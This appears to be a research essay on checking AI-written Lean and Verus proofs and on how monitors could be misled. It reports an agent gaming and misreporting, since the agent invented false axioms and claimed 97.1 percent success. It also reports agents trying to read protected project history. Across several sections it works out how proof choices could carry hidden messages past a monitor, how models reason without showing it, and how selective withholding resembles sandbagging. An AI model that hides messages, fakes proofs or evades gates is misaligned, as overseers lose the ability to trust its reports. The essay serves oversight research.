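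At 13 million lines, the proof is too large for most outsiders to check on their own equipment, and even Buzzard had to borrow a machine from the company whose proof he was checking. But checking it did not require anyone to read those lines, and an expert could still tell which argument the proof follows. In *FLT* (2026), Buzzard identified it as a 1995 presentation of Andrew Wiles's original argument, not the modern proof he had been formalizing himself.

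Compiling is also a weaker test than it appears, because Lean code can run programs during compilation that interfere with the result, which is the subject of the third question. *SafeVerify* compares a submission with its specification and guards against both this interference and added axioms. Hatfield (2026) described a simpler home-made check on Lean's discussion forum, which banned 19 terms such as `sorry` and listed each proof's axioms. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, pointed to `comparator` instead.

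### A Lean proof beside a different written proof

Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. An AI system told to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts any proof of the statement, so it may fill a gap in the original or use a different argument.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, shows that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it gives little indication of how often a good model mistranslates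 an ordinary paper.

The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, provided that the Lean statement is correct. But the Lean file doesn't verify the English argument, which is what people will read to understand why the theorem is true. A monitor would face the same problem if a model supplied a readable explanation beside a formal proof, because the kernel would check only the proof.

### Invented axioms in a cryptographic library

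In OpenAI's release, nobody had tried to pass off a corollary as the main theorem. By contrast, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reported proofs it had not found.

The software was curve25519-dalek, a library of encryption code that the messaging app Signal uses. A team of developers had already verified it by hand with Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs meet their specifications. In Verus, the programmer writes what must be true before a function runs in a `requires` clause and what will be true afterward in an `ensures` clause. An automated solver then tries to prove that the second follows from the first. The programmer can write `admit()` in place of a missing proof, like `sorry` in Lean.

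Sun and colleagues replaced the human proofs with `admit()`, which left 1,178 gaps. They then had an early version of their system, CryptoProver, fill the gaps over 24 runs and 52 hours. At the end, the agent reported success on 97.1 percent of the library's verification conditions.

The researchers audited the whole library by hand and found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs, and the eleventh was true but the agent had not proved it. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others. The agent had taken the verifier's output for each separate module as evidence of success, but that output showed none of these problems.

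The false axioms all had the same flaw, which was to promise something about an output without saying where the output came from. The worst concerned a function that compresses a point on a curve into a string of bytes. In simplified notation, with a sound version added for comparison:

```
invented axiom
  for any point and any s_bytes
  ensures   s_bytes == compress(point)

sound version
  for any point and any s_bytes
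  requires  the code computed s_bytes from point
  ensures   s_bytes == compress(point)
```

Under the axiom, any string of bytes is the correct compression of any point. A proof that uses it would be accepted even if the code returned random bytes, so the axiom would hide the kind of bug that verification is meant to catch. The axiom is also contradictory, because it makes two different strings of bytes equal to the compression of the same point.

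The agent could have done the work honestly. When the researchers told it to prove the 11 axioms as they stood, it proved none, as expected, because most were false. But in a fresh session, the same model restated all 11 properties correctly and proved them for $45. Every invented axiom the researchers traced came late in a long session, when the agent was rereading a growing record of its own attempts. GPT-5 had likewise added axioms to the logic problems mainly when it was stuck. These findings do not settle whether the agent had anything like an intention to cheat, but the 97.1 percent figure would have misled a user who relied on it, whether or not the agent had such an intention.

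### Rules and gates

The agent had been told not to add axioms. Sun and colleagues call an instruction like this in the prompt a rule. A gate is a check that the surrounding software runs to enforce a rule, whatever the agent reports. The researchers concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions". In the first campaign, only one of the three relevant rules had a gate, the rule against changing the specification, and it held for all 451 rounds of work. The agent broke the other two rules, which prohibited adding axioms and breaking neighboring modules.

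They then built eight gates, which run after each round:

| Gate | The round fails if the agent |
|---|---|
| Admit-count | fills no gap |
| Axiom-drift | adds an axiom |
| Spec-drift | changes the specification it is supposed to prove |
| Sibling-Verus | leaves an error in any file it edited or in the surrounding part of the library |
| Tooling-drift | edits the verifier's settings or the gates themselves |
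| Git-recovery | looks up old source code, which may contain the human proofs |
| Frozen-edit | edits a protected file |
| Forbidden-construct | adds a command that skips a proof in some other way |

Most of these are simple comparisons. If Ax(s) is the set of axiom names in a state s of the library, the axiom gate requires

```
Ax(after the round) ⊆ Ax(at the start of the task)
```

The software keeps its own copy of the starting state out of the agent's reach, so the agent cannot pass by altering both sides of the comparison. However, the gate compares only names, so an agent could pass it by keeping an axiom's name and rewriting its content. The main experiments therefore also protected the files that hold the axioms.

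With the gates in place, Claude Opus 4.8 filled 1,430 of 1,433 gaps in a similar task. It left open the same three that the human experts had left open. This result is more useful than the earlier 97.1 percent because the agent's unfinished work was labeled as unfinished.

The main experiment was harder because the agent had to write the internal specifications as well as the proofs. People supplied a trusted collection of basic facts and the contracts for the library's public functions. Claude Fable 5 finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $467. The final check found no errors, and all 48 axioms it found came from the trusted collection.

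For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same task and written constraints but none of CryptoProver's tools or gates. The run cost $1,117. The model reported that it was done, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. It also tried 38 times to look into the project's history and five times to fetch material, but the sealed environment blocked every attempt.

This comparison can't show how much the gates contributed, because CryptoProver also restarts stalled sessions and gives the agent special search tools. But there is some direct evidence that the gates matter. In early trials they rejected a weakened specification and an edited verifier. In a later trial the whole library passed verification, but the agent had changed a protected file. The gate rejected the result, the software restored the file, and the agent produced an acceptable version in the next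 round.

The agent could safely write its own internal specifications, even though some were false, because the contracts for the public functions were fixed and still had to be proved. An internal specification that is too strong for the code can't be proved, and if it is too weak, the next step of the proof lacks a fact it needs. Similarly, a reader of a Lean file can ignore thousands of intermediate lemmas as long as the final statement, its definitions and its axioms are right.

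### What gates cannot read

Gates and tools such as `comparator` can therefore rule out undeclared axioms and changed statements almost entirely, at least as long as the software that runs them is sound. They compare the finished work with something a person has already approved, so any mistake in what the person approved remains.

Sun and colleagues show that the code meets its contracts, but they do not claim that the contracts are adequate or that the library is secure. For instance, an attacker may be able to learn a secret key from how long a calculation takes, and the contracts don't cover timing. The trusted collection also contains a fact about shifting binary numbers that its human authors had not proved. The AI's proofs rely on this fact, as the human ones do, and the check that blocks new assumptions doesn't block it because it was already there.

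The researchers also verified an implementation of ChaCha20, an encryption method, against a formal version of its published standard that people had written and checked. The verification took the AI 15 minutes and cost about $4. Under a weaker contract that promised only that the output would be as long as the input, a program that returned the message unencrypted would have passed every gate.

A small audit suggests that mismatches are common when nobody has looked for them. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's four questions to 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The audit left another 20 reported mismatches for later. In most of those, the file proved something about its own definition while the page described the real thing. AI systems write the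 site and carried out the audit, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The mechanical questions also revealed problems, mostly harmless. A new release of Lean stopped two files from compiling and added a standard axiom to those listed for eight theorems, although nobody had edited the files.

Developers can reduce how much people have to check. An earlier OpenAI release of ten results listed its twelve main Lean statements, with the location and axioms of each. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader could check those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Testing also helps, since a program that tried small numbers would immediately find the counterexample to Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it would find nothing wrong with the version restricted to multiples of 4, because that version is true. Only a reader who knows what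 Fermat claimed can tell that it is not his theorem.

Expert readers may miss such things too. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass `comparator`, and that the flaw will take at least 48 hours to expose even with at least two experienced Lean programmers examining the proof. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. A model that wanted to mislead its users would be safer using a wrong statement, since a repaired kernel would still accept it.

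## Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the freedom to choose among valid proofs

Even when the statement is exactly right, whoever writes a proof has a lot of freedom, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the kernel accepts them all. In an extreme example, two Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 prove identical statements, but one is about 230 times as long as the other.

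### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros govern how regularly prime numbers occur. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released proofs of the hypothesis and of a more general version, both found with the company's model Claude.

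Alpöge published Lean code and a short announcement, but no paper setting out the argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Readers who want to know what he proved need only two of those files. One states the propositions, and the other proves them by citing results from the other files.

There was little risk of proving the wrong statement, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the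 copy of Mathlib used for the proof matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions that give the statement its meaning.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter version, with a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of the original and the compact edition, which prove the same five theorems from Lean's three standard axioms. The short version is a rewrite of the long one, so it is not an independent proof, but it shows that more than 99 percent of the original lines were unnecessary.

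When Alpöge released the proof, he predicted that others would soon simplify it. A few days later he wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He also admitted that he had padded a written version of the argument to more than 250,000 pages as a joke, and that it was actually about 60,000. Nothing suggests that either Lean proof hides anything. The first was long because its author was in a hurry and kept whatever worked.

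### Counting the choices

A choice among N acceptable proofs can covertly carry at most log₂ N bits. Suppose the writer and receiver have agreed on a numbered list of the proofs, so that the writer sends a number by submitting the corresponding proof. A k-bit message can take 2ᵏ different values, and each value needs its own proof, so 2ᵏ cannot exceed N and k cannot exceed log₂ N.

Take a proof with ten lemmas, or intermediate results, none of which depends on another. Any of the ten can come first, any of the other nine second, and so on, which gives 10! possible orders. Suppose that the proof also contains twenty names and that the writer has eight plausible options for each:

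```
order of ten lemmas        10! = 3,628,800    log₂ 10!  ≈ 21.8 bits
twenty names, 8 options    8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰          log₂ 8²⁰  = 60 bits
both together              10! × 8²⁰                    ≈ 81.8 bits
```

Independent choices multiply the number of possible proofs, so the bits of information they carry add up. Together, the choices can encode a 17-letter message without changing the mathematics.

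Real proofs often leave less room than this. If the lemmas form two chains of five, in which each lemma relies on the one before it, only 252 orders are possible, worth about 8 bits. A single chain of ten has one possible order and carries nothing. A writer who wants to escape notice is also limited, because each option should turn up about as often as it does in honest proofs. If option i has probability pᵢ in honest proofs, the most that one choice can carry is its entropy:

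```
H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

When honest authors pick one of the eight names half the time and divide the rest evenly among the other seven, H is 2.4 bits instead of 3, so the twenty names carry at most 48 bits instead of 60.

*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) roughly measures one kind of choice in real proofs. Lean proofs consist largely of tactics, commands that each build part of a proof. At the points where a tactic finishes a goal, Bourigault's program tried a fixed set of 15 alternatives. It found 2.2 to 3.4 valid ones per point, and at least two at 55 to 74 percent of the points. This is between half a bit and two bits per point, so a proof with a hundred such points could carry 50 to 200 bits in its tactics alone. The true figure is probably higher, because the program searched for shorter proofs and skipped alternatives that would have made them longer.

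The room for a hidden message in a proof depends on the proof's length as well as the freedom at each step. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 4,357-line Lean proof of an olympiad problem, written by the AI system Seed-Prover, that has 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. For that problem, Lean would reduce the total room for a message only if each character of Lean could carry less than a sixteenth of what a character of English can.

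In a proof as long as Alpöge's, even a very low rate of free choices would leave room for a hidden message. With one free choice between two options per thousand lines, 17 million lines could carry about 17,400 bits, or two kilobytes, which is roughly a page of text. The compact edition could carry 76 bits at the same rate. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why shortening a proof is worth considering as a defense.

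### Renaming, sorting and deleting

Names and order are the easiest choices to remove. In the example with ten lemmas and twenty names, numbering everything and sorting the lemmas alphabetically by their statements removes all 81.8 bits and takes almost no computation. But readers lose any information the names would have given them, as with DeepSeek-R1's `Adores`.

Unused steps give a writer more room than names do, because they can state any true fact. This version of the swap theorem contains the number 4831, which has nothing to do with the theorem:

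```lean
theorem swap_with_extra (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  have extra : 4831 + 0 = 4831 := rfl
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

A program can safely delete `extra`, since no later line refers to it. Deletions of unused or ineffective material made up 51.6 percent of the edits in Bourigault's collection. But a writer could replace the last line with this:

```lean
  (And.intro extra (And.intro h.right h.left)).right
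```

The new line pairs the irrelevant fact with the real proof and then takes only the real proof from the pair. Because the line mentions `extra`, a search for unused names would leave the fact in place. A program has to simplify the expression to remove the fact, using the rule that the right half of a pair is whatever the writer put there.

A commenter on Hacker News reported that nothing referred to 204 of Alpöge's files, whereas the makers of the interactive map found that every file except the final one is imported by another. Both could be right, depending on what "unused" means, since a file can import another without using anything in it.

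### Shortening proofs automatically

Gu and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite Lean proofs in fewer tokens, the small pieces a program splits code into. Their system first deletes tactics that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the system keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from it.

After eight rounds, the average proof in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, had shrunk from 334 tokens to 75. On PutnamBench, which draws on a harder contest for college students, the average fell from 1,468 tokens to 811. The average reduction per proof was 87.9 percent for miniF2F, 57.2 percent for PutnamBench, and 49 percent for four olympiad proofs by Seed-Prover. The eight rounds required 2,432 candidate rewrites for each miniF2F or PutnamBench proof. Longer proofs were harder to shorten.

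This would remove any message in the padding, but it is an incomplete defense. The length measure ignores comments and does not penalize long names, so a developer would have to standardize those separately. The optimizer is also a language model, and it makes some of the choices that remain in the shortened proof. Like a paraphraser for English, it might be able to decode the original model's message and preserve it. A model too weak to do that may also be unable to shorten a difficult proof.

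LeanPolish instead follows fixed rules, trying the tactics on its list in a set order and accepting the first one that works, so the original author no longer makes that choice. The table shows how much of each collection it removed in a single pass.

| Proofs | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench | 6.1% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 on the 2025 Putnam contest | 2.6% |
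| AxiomProver on the 2025 Putnam contest | 1.3% |
| Aristotle on the 2025 olympiad | 0.3–0.5% |
| Part of Mathlib, written by people | 0.27% |

Repeating the process until nothing changed raised the first two figures to 27.5 and 16.1 percent. The proofs with the lowest figures contain little padding, but their authors may still have had many options, because LeanPolish generally leaves a step alone if it names a particular lemma or divides the argument into cases. Bourigault made this rule to keep proofs easy to maintain, but it also leaves in place the choices that are hardest to standardize.

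### The search for a single standard proof

One way to produce a canonical form is to replace every use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof and then simplify the result. This removes the author's choice of how to divide the argument, but it can make the proof enormous. Suppose that thirty lemmas build on a basic fact. The first uses the fact twice, and each of the others uses the previous lemma twice. The expanded proof then contains 2³⁰ copies of the fact, more than a billion. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a 1982 paper on how derivations grow under this kind of rewriting.

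Even then, some differences remain, and in ordinary mathematics proofs can differ in method. For example, one proof of the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n shows that if the formula holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. Another works by writing the sum forwards and backwards and adding the two term by term.

A stricter rule would accept only the shortest proof and, if several tied, the one that came first alphabetically. Exactly one proof would satisfy this rule, so the capacity would be log₂ 1, or zero. But nobody has a practical way to find that proof. Checking one candidate is usually quick, but there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, which at 300 bits already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever search can skip most of them. However, a method that always found shortest proofs quickly could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions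 can be checked quickly. P would then equal NP, which most experts believe is false.

Programs can therefore shorten a proof but can't confirm that the result is the shortest possible. Bourigault does not claim that LeanPolish's results are as short as possible. The final proof depends on the one the program starts with, so it still reflects some of the original author's choices.

A hidden message is most likely to survive a rewrite if it is in the proof's choice of lemmas and overall strategy. Sernau and colleagues removed more than 99 percent of the lines from the Riemann proof by reworking the existing argument, not by finding a new one. A message in the proof's strategy could survive such a rewrite for the same reason that codes based on meaning survive paraphrasing in English.

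The choice of strategy may not convey much of a message, though. Choosing among eight workable strategies for a simple lemma can convey three bits, but a hard theorem may have only one known strategy, and for the Riemann hypothesis people had searched for 167 years without finding any. To send a long message through its strategies, a model would need a proof with many easy parts.

### Passing on only the verdict

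Paul Christiano noted in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) that an AI can choose among valid proofs based on how they will affect the reader. The surest remedy is to let no one read the proof. Lean's proof irrelevance makes this practical because later work does not depend on which valid proof the model chose.

But the file still contains text that the model wrote. To get the full benefit, a developer would have a program check the proof, delete it, and report only whether it was valid. If people had chosen the statement to be proved in advance, the report would carry at most one bit, provided it came at a fixed time, since a delay could also carry information. With 100 theorems to prove, a model could still send up to 100 bits by choosing which proofs to withhold.

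A bare verdict is enough for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. It is less useful for software, because the user needs the program itself, with its own names and structure. In mathematics, a bare verdict leaves out much of what people want from a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by looking forward to work explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof, which nobody could learn from a verdict.

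### Proofs that nobody has read

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to relying on such verdicts at all. Their paper, dated two days before Alpöge's announcement, attacks OpenAI's October release. Nearly fifty years earlier, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticize it, generalize it and absorb it into their shared knowledge. This process takes scarce human attention. DeMillo and Lipton call the release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" because it adds more to the literature than anyone can examine. They argue that when machines solve problems and nobody comes to understand the solutions, they produce a collection of "dead logical artifacts".

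De Toffoli and Duede make a similar complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, which they think AI proofs have failed to do. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified but describes this as "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not studied the arguments and convinced himself.

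In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) replies to the general complaint that AI proofs give no insight. His 1980s doctoral thesis was on how a computer might understand a program by rewriting it in terms of familiar patterns. He suggests that an obscure proof may have clearer equivalents, which software could look for by restating the proof using concepts from a shared library and replacing each recurring passage with a single definition. He regards length, not counting the library, as an obvious first measure of how comprehensible a proof is.

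The Riemann proof supports Letovsky's claim that an AI proof can become much shorter, and the shortening took only five days. There is less evidence so far that the shorter version is easy to understand. The proof's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest text was apparently not the clearest. At one line a minute, even the compact edition would take more than seven months of full-time reading. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. As of November 22, the guide derived the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it proved outright.

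DeMillo and Lipton are right that people don't understand a proof just because a kernel has accepted it. But the theorem is true whether or not people understand the proof, and a checked proof gives them something reliable to study and rewrite.

Rewriting a proof can hurt a monitor's work more than a mathematician's, so a developer who standardizes proofs before passing them on should keep the originals for anyone who investigates the model.

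### Convenience and concealment

Models choose among valid proofs for convenience. Gu and colleagues report that provers rewarded only for correctness write long proofs with redundant steps and use powerful automated tactics where a simple step would do. LeanPolish removed far more from some of these proofs than from Mathlib. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done something similar with a statement when it chose a reading that made a theorem trivial. A tendency to do whatever completes the task is enough to explain all these cases.

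Choices made for convenience can reveal information that nobody meant to send. Bourigault's program originally stopped at the first tactic that worked and recorded the ones that had failed before it. A model trained on these records learned to pick the successful tactic every time. Always choosing whichever tactic came latest on the menu, without considering the mathematics, worked just as well, because the recorded failures showed how far the program had got. When Bourigault had the program try the whole menu, the trained model's accuracy fell to 70.1 percent. Recovering information from a valid proof is therefore weak evidence that its author put it there on purpose.

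Evidence of concealment would have to show that a model's choice of proof depends on a secret or on who will read the proof. Padding does not show this, because training that ignores length would produce it anyway. Models can hide short messages in English, and some have used arbitrary choices to keep track of a hidden calculation, so they may well be able to do something similar in Lean. Neither the Riemann proofs nor the work on proof shortening provides evidence about whether a model would do this without being told to.

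In a direct test, researchers would give a model a random secret and a theorem to prove, then ask another copy of the model to recover the secret from the proof. Proofs by a model with no secret would show how often the copy succeeds by guessing. To find out whether models pass on secrets strategically, researchers would give the model a reason to do so, such as a reward that both copies share, without instructing it to hide the secret in the proof. They could then change the names in the proofs, sort their parts and shorten them before the second copy reads them, to see which choices had carried the secret.

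## Planning and withheld effort that the proof does not show

Renaming, sorting and shortening the submitted proof cannot recover the plans the model made and dropped along the way, because those plans were never in it. One system's search logs give an idea of how much a submitted proof leaves out.

### Searching for proofs in Iris

Iris is a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and share memory. Its proofs are among the hardest in software verification, and proving a single lemma can take an expert days. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris's core and had an AI system called Aria prove them again in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Aria pairs Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, with software that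 submits each attempt to Coq and returns any error. The agent had no internet access and could not look up the old proofs. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours.

Nobody told the agent how to approach a proof. The logs show it deciding which earlier lemmas to apply, how to split a goal and order the parts, when to look up a definition, and when to abandon an approach and go back. It often began by looking for a similar lemma nearby and adapting its proof.

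The finished proof names the lemmas it uses and shows how the successful attempt divided the goal, but it doesn't show which nearby proof the agent used as a template, which lemmas the agent considered and rejected, or how often the agent failed. The agent proved 79 percent of the lemmas on its first attempt, but one took 28 retries. The average was 0.51 retries per lemma, or about 2,200 rejected attempts that do not appear in the finished files.

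Counting rejected attempts still misses much of the agent's work. The module that connects the logic to program code had the lowest maximum number of retries per lemma of the four modules, at 11, but its lemmas took nearly the longest on average. The agent evidently did much of its reasoning before it submitted anything.

A second agent then rewrote each accepted proof in better style. It worked in a fresh session and was given the proof but not the search that produced it. In one example, the original proof handled every subgoal separately and included a long run of lines containing only the command `done`. The rewritten proof handled the routine cases with one command and spelled out the two that needed an argument. It reads much like the human expert's proof, but a monitor would be wrong to treat it as a record of how the first agent worked.

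Kan and colleagues could describe the agent's strategy because they had the logs. If the agent had been allowed to write only formal text, the logs would have contained only commands, edits and errors.

### What human experts leave out

People's finished proofs omit just as much. For *What's in a Proof?* (2025), Jain, Barke and colleagues recorded eight experts at Microsoft Research as they worked on small verification tasks. Four used Verus and four used F\*, another language that combines programs with proofs. An editor extension logged every edit, pause and call to the verifier, more than 18,000 events.

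One F\* expert called the verifier between 30 and 50 times in each quarter of a task. A Verus expert spent most of a session on a seemingly simple property of parts of a list, then restated it using "for all", which worked immediately. The finished code would show only that last version.

The same expert described starting with the specification and then adding `assume(false)`. This line assumes a contradiction, so the verifier accepts everything after it, and the expert can gradually replace it with real reasoning. Using the line temporarily is good practice, but leaving it in a finished proof would be as bad as the false axioms that the AI agent invented for the cryptographic library. In the two F\* sessions that put the most early effort into the specification, the experts kept some part of the work deferred, in this way or a similar one, for 77 percent of the time on average. Both sessions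 succeeded, and their typical time was the shortest of any group. Eight people are too few to establish which strategy is best, but they do show that honest experts leave their planning out of the finished proof.

An auditor therefore cannot treat a missing plan as a sign of deceit. A developer could log an AI agent's edits and verifier calls in the same way, and that log would not depend on the agent's honesty. But for both people and models, it would show only that a pause occurred, not what happened during it.

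### Thinking in English before writing Lean

Some Lean provers can work with or without a chain of thought in ordinary language, and the difference in their scores roughly shows how much the informal thinking contributes. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. The prover comes in two versions, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A theorem counts as proved if any attempt succeeds.

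| | Attempts per theorem | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large version, miniF2F | 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Large version, miniF2F | 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| Large version, miniF2F | 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Large version, PutnamBench | 1,024 | 49 of 658 | 16 of 658 |
| Small version, miniF2F | 8,192 | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| Small version, PutnamBench | 1,024 | 11 of 658 | 23 of 658 |

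On miniF2F, the large version wrote an average of 6,752 tokens per attempt with thinking and 762 without. If the proofs were about equally long in both modes, nearly nine-tenths of what it wrote when thinking was outside the formal proof. Extra computation does not fully explain the benefit of thinking, since 32 attempts with thinking proved 82.4 percent of the theorems using about 216,000 tokens, while 8,192 attempts without it proved 78.3 percent using about 6.2 million.

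The thinking mode received additional training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of thinking. The small version also did better on PutnamBench without thinking. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to a trick it used repeatedly with Lean's functions for the sizes of sets, so the result may be weak evidence about thinking in general.

Thinking also helped other provers, though by very different amounts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), the prover's predecessor, did better with thinking in most settings. In *MA-LoT* (2025), switching off a long chain of thought lowered a prover's score only from 51.6 to 49.2 percent. The agent in *MechMath* (2026) drafts an informal proof before the formal one. Without the draft, it failed completely on one of four Putnam problems.

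A model's thinking apparently has to suit Lean. *FormalMATH* (2025) found that models did best when they produced their own chain of thought, less well when they also received a solution in ordinary language, and worst with neither. *FormalMATH* examined one failure, in which the supplied solution left out parameters and separate cases that Lean required.

A plan written in English may also differ from the proof that follows. Ren and colleagues noticed during training that their model's proofs often departed from the lemmas it had listed in its thinking. They began penalizing proofs that left out planned lemmas, and accuracy improved, especially on complex theorems. A monitor could use a similar check to see whether a model followed its stated plan, but the check would not show whether the model had another reason for choosing that plan.

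### Answers without any written working

These comparisons measure only the thinking that a model writes down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested unwritten thinking in 13 models by having them answer immediately. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and another was to evaluate an expression with five to seven nested operations. The researchers repeated both tasks with the numbers from 1 to 100 placed before the answer as filler. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

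| | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

The researchers accessed the models through a commercial service and could not control how each company ran its models, so the differences between models are approximate. Technical restrictions may also have distorted the effect of the filler for every model here except Opus 4.5. Even so, GPT-5.5 could apparently do nearly all the arithmetic that GPT-5.2 mostly got wrong without writing out its reasoning, so it would not need a formal trace to find such answers.

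In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5 percent of the odd products without filler and 44.5 percent with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications did not fall. This condition is easy to check, since a product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit, and filler gave Opus 4.5 no significant help with two harder conditions. But the behavior resembles small-scale sandbagging, because the model selectively withheld answers without any visible reasoning about which ones to withhold.

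Lean code might also serve as filler. While a model writes the routine parts of a proof, it could use the same tokens to compute something unrelated. Baherwani and colleagues tested number sequences, lists of words and symbols as filler, but not code or proofs. When they used reinforcement learning to try to make a Qwen model work on one question while writing out its reasoning about another, the model learned to earn the reward without doing so.

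Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do unseen. It builds on Google DeepMind researchers' idea of finding the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person can interpret, such as a written chain of thought. This chain's length depends on how the developer built the model, so requiring Lean instead of English would not shorten the computation between one written token and the next.

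### Banning informal thinking

To make the whole trace formal, a developer would have to forbid the model from thinking in English. The large DeepSeek prover would then lose about two-thirds of its PutnamBench proofs. A model trained from the start to explore in Lean might lose fewer, since it could try out and discard lemmas there. But monitors would no longer see admissions like DeepSeek-R1's remark that its reading of a premise made the theorem trivial.

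The ban would also be hard to enforce. When Ren and colleagues turned thinking off, the large version often put short English comments into its proof code, apparently as a substitute. Deleting the comments afterward would not help, because the model would already have used them. The developer would have to block comments while the model was writing. Names can also contain plans, as in a step called `suffices_to_check_even_n`, so software could assign neutral names such as `h1` and `h2` as the model writes. These restrictions might lower accuracy further, as a rigid grammar did in Perrier's experiment.

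Even with every such channel closed, the model could still plan internally, so a ban would remove only the planning that a monitor can read. For a model like GPT-5.5, which can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, a ban seems worse than requiring a Lean proof alongside the English.

### Making strategy explicit

Another reply is that a system can record strategy as structured data instead of free text. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) does this for proofs about cryptography in the proof assistant EasyCrypt, though its purpose is to make agents more effective, not to monitor them. At each point in a proof, the agent makes the strategic choice of what kind of step to take and which lemma or assumption to use, and a program called the proof-state compiler works out the exact command.

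In the researchers' running example, the agent decides to use a lemma named `Alossless_F` for a call to another procedure. EasyCrypt rejects its first command because it cannot work out which module, or unit of the program, the lemma should apply to. The compiler reads the answer off the current goal. With `M` standing for the module's longer name, the two commands are:

```
agent's attempt     call (Alossless_F _ _)
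compiler's version  call (Alossless_F (<: M) _)
```

The remaining blank is a condition of the lemma. The compiler fills it only if the proof already contains exactly that condition as an assumption, and otherwise leaves it for the agent to prove. The compiler never replaces the agent's chosen lemma with another.

This separation makes failures easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that agents working directly with EasyCrypt often chose the right lemma, had a few commands rejected over details, and switched to a worse plan that was easier to write. A monitor could not tell whether such an agent had lost confidence in the idea or had only got the syntax wrong. When software handles the syntax, dropping a useful lemma is more clearly the agent's decision.

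ShannonProver also keeps a tree of the proof states that EasyCrypt has accepted, with notes on which attempts failed and why. Several agents can explore different branches, and a fixed program controls when agents start and stop. A separate agent divides the main theorem into lemmas. Given only the specification and the main theorem, the system completed a proof about ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used encryption scheme, in about five hours. Ma and colleagues estimate that experts originally needed several months.

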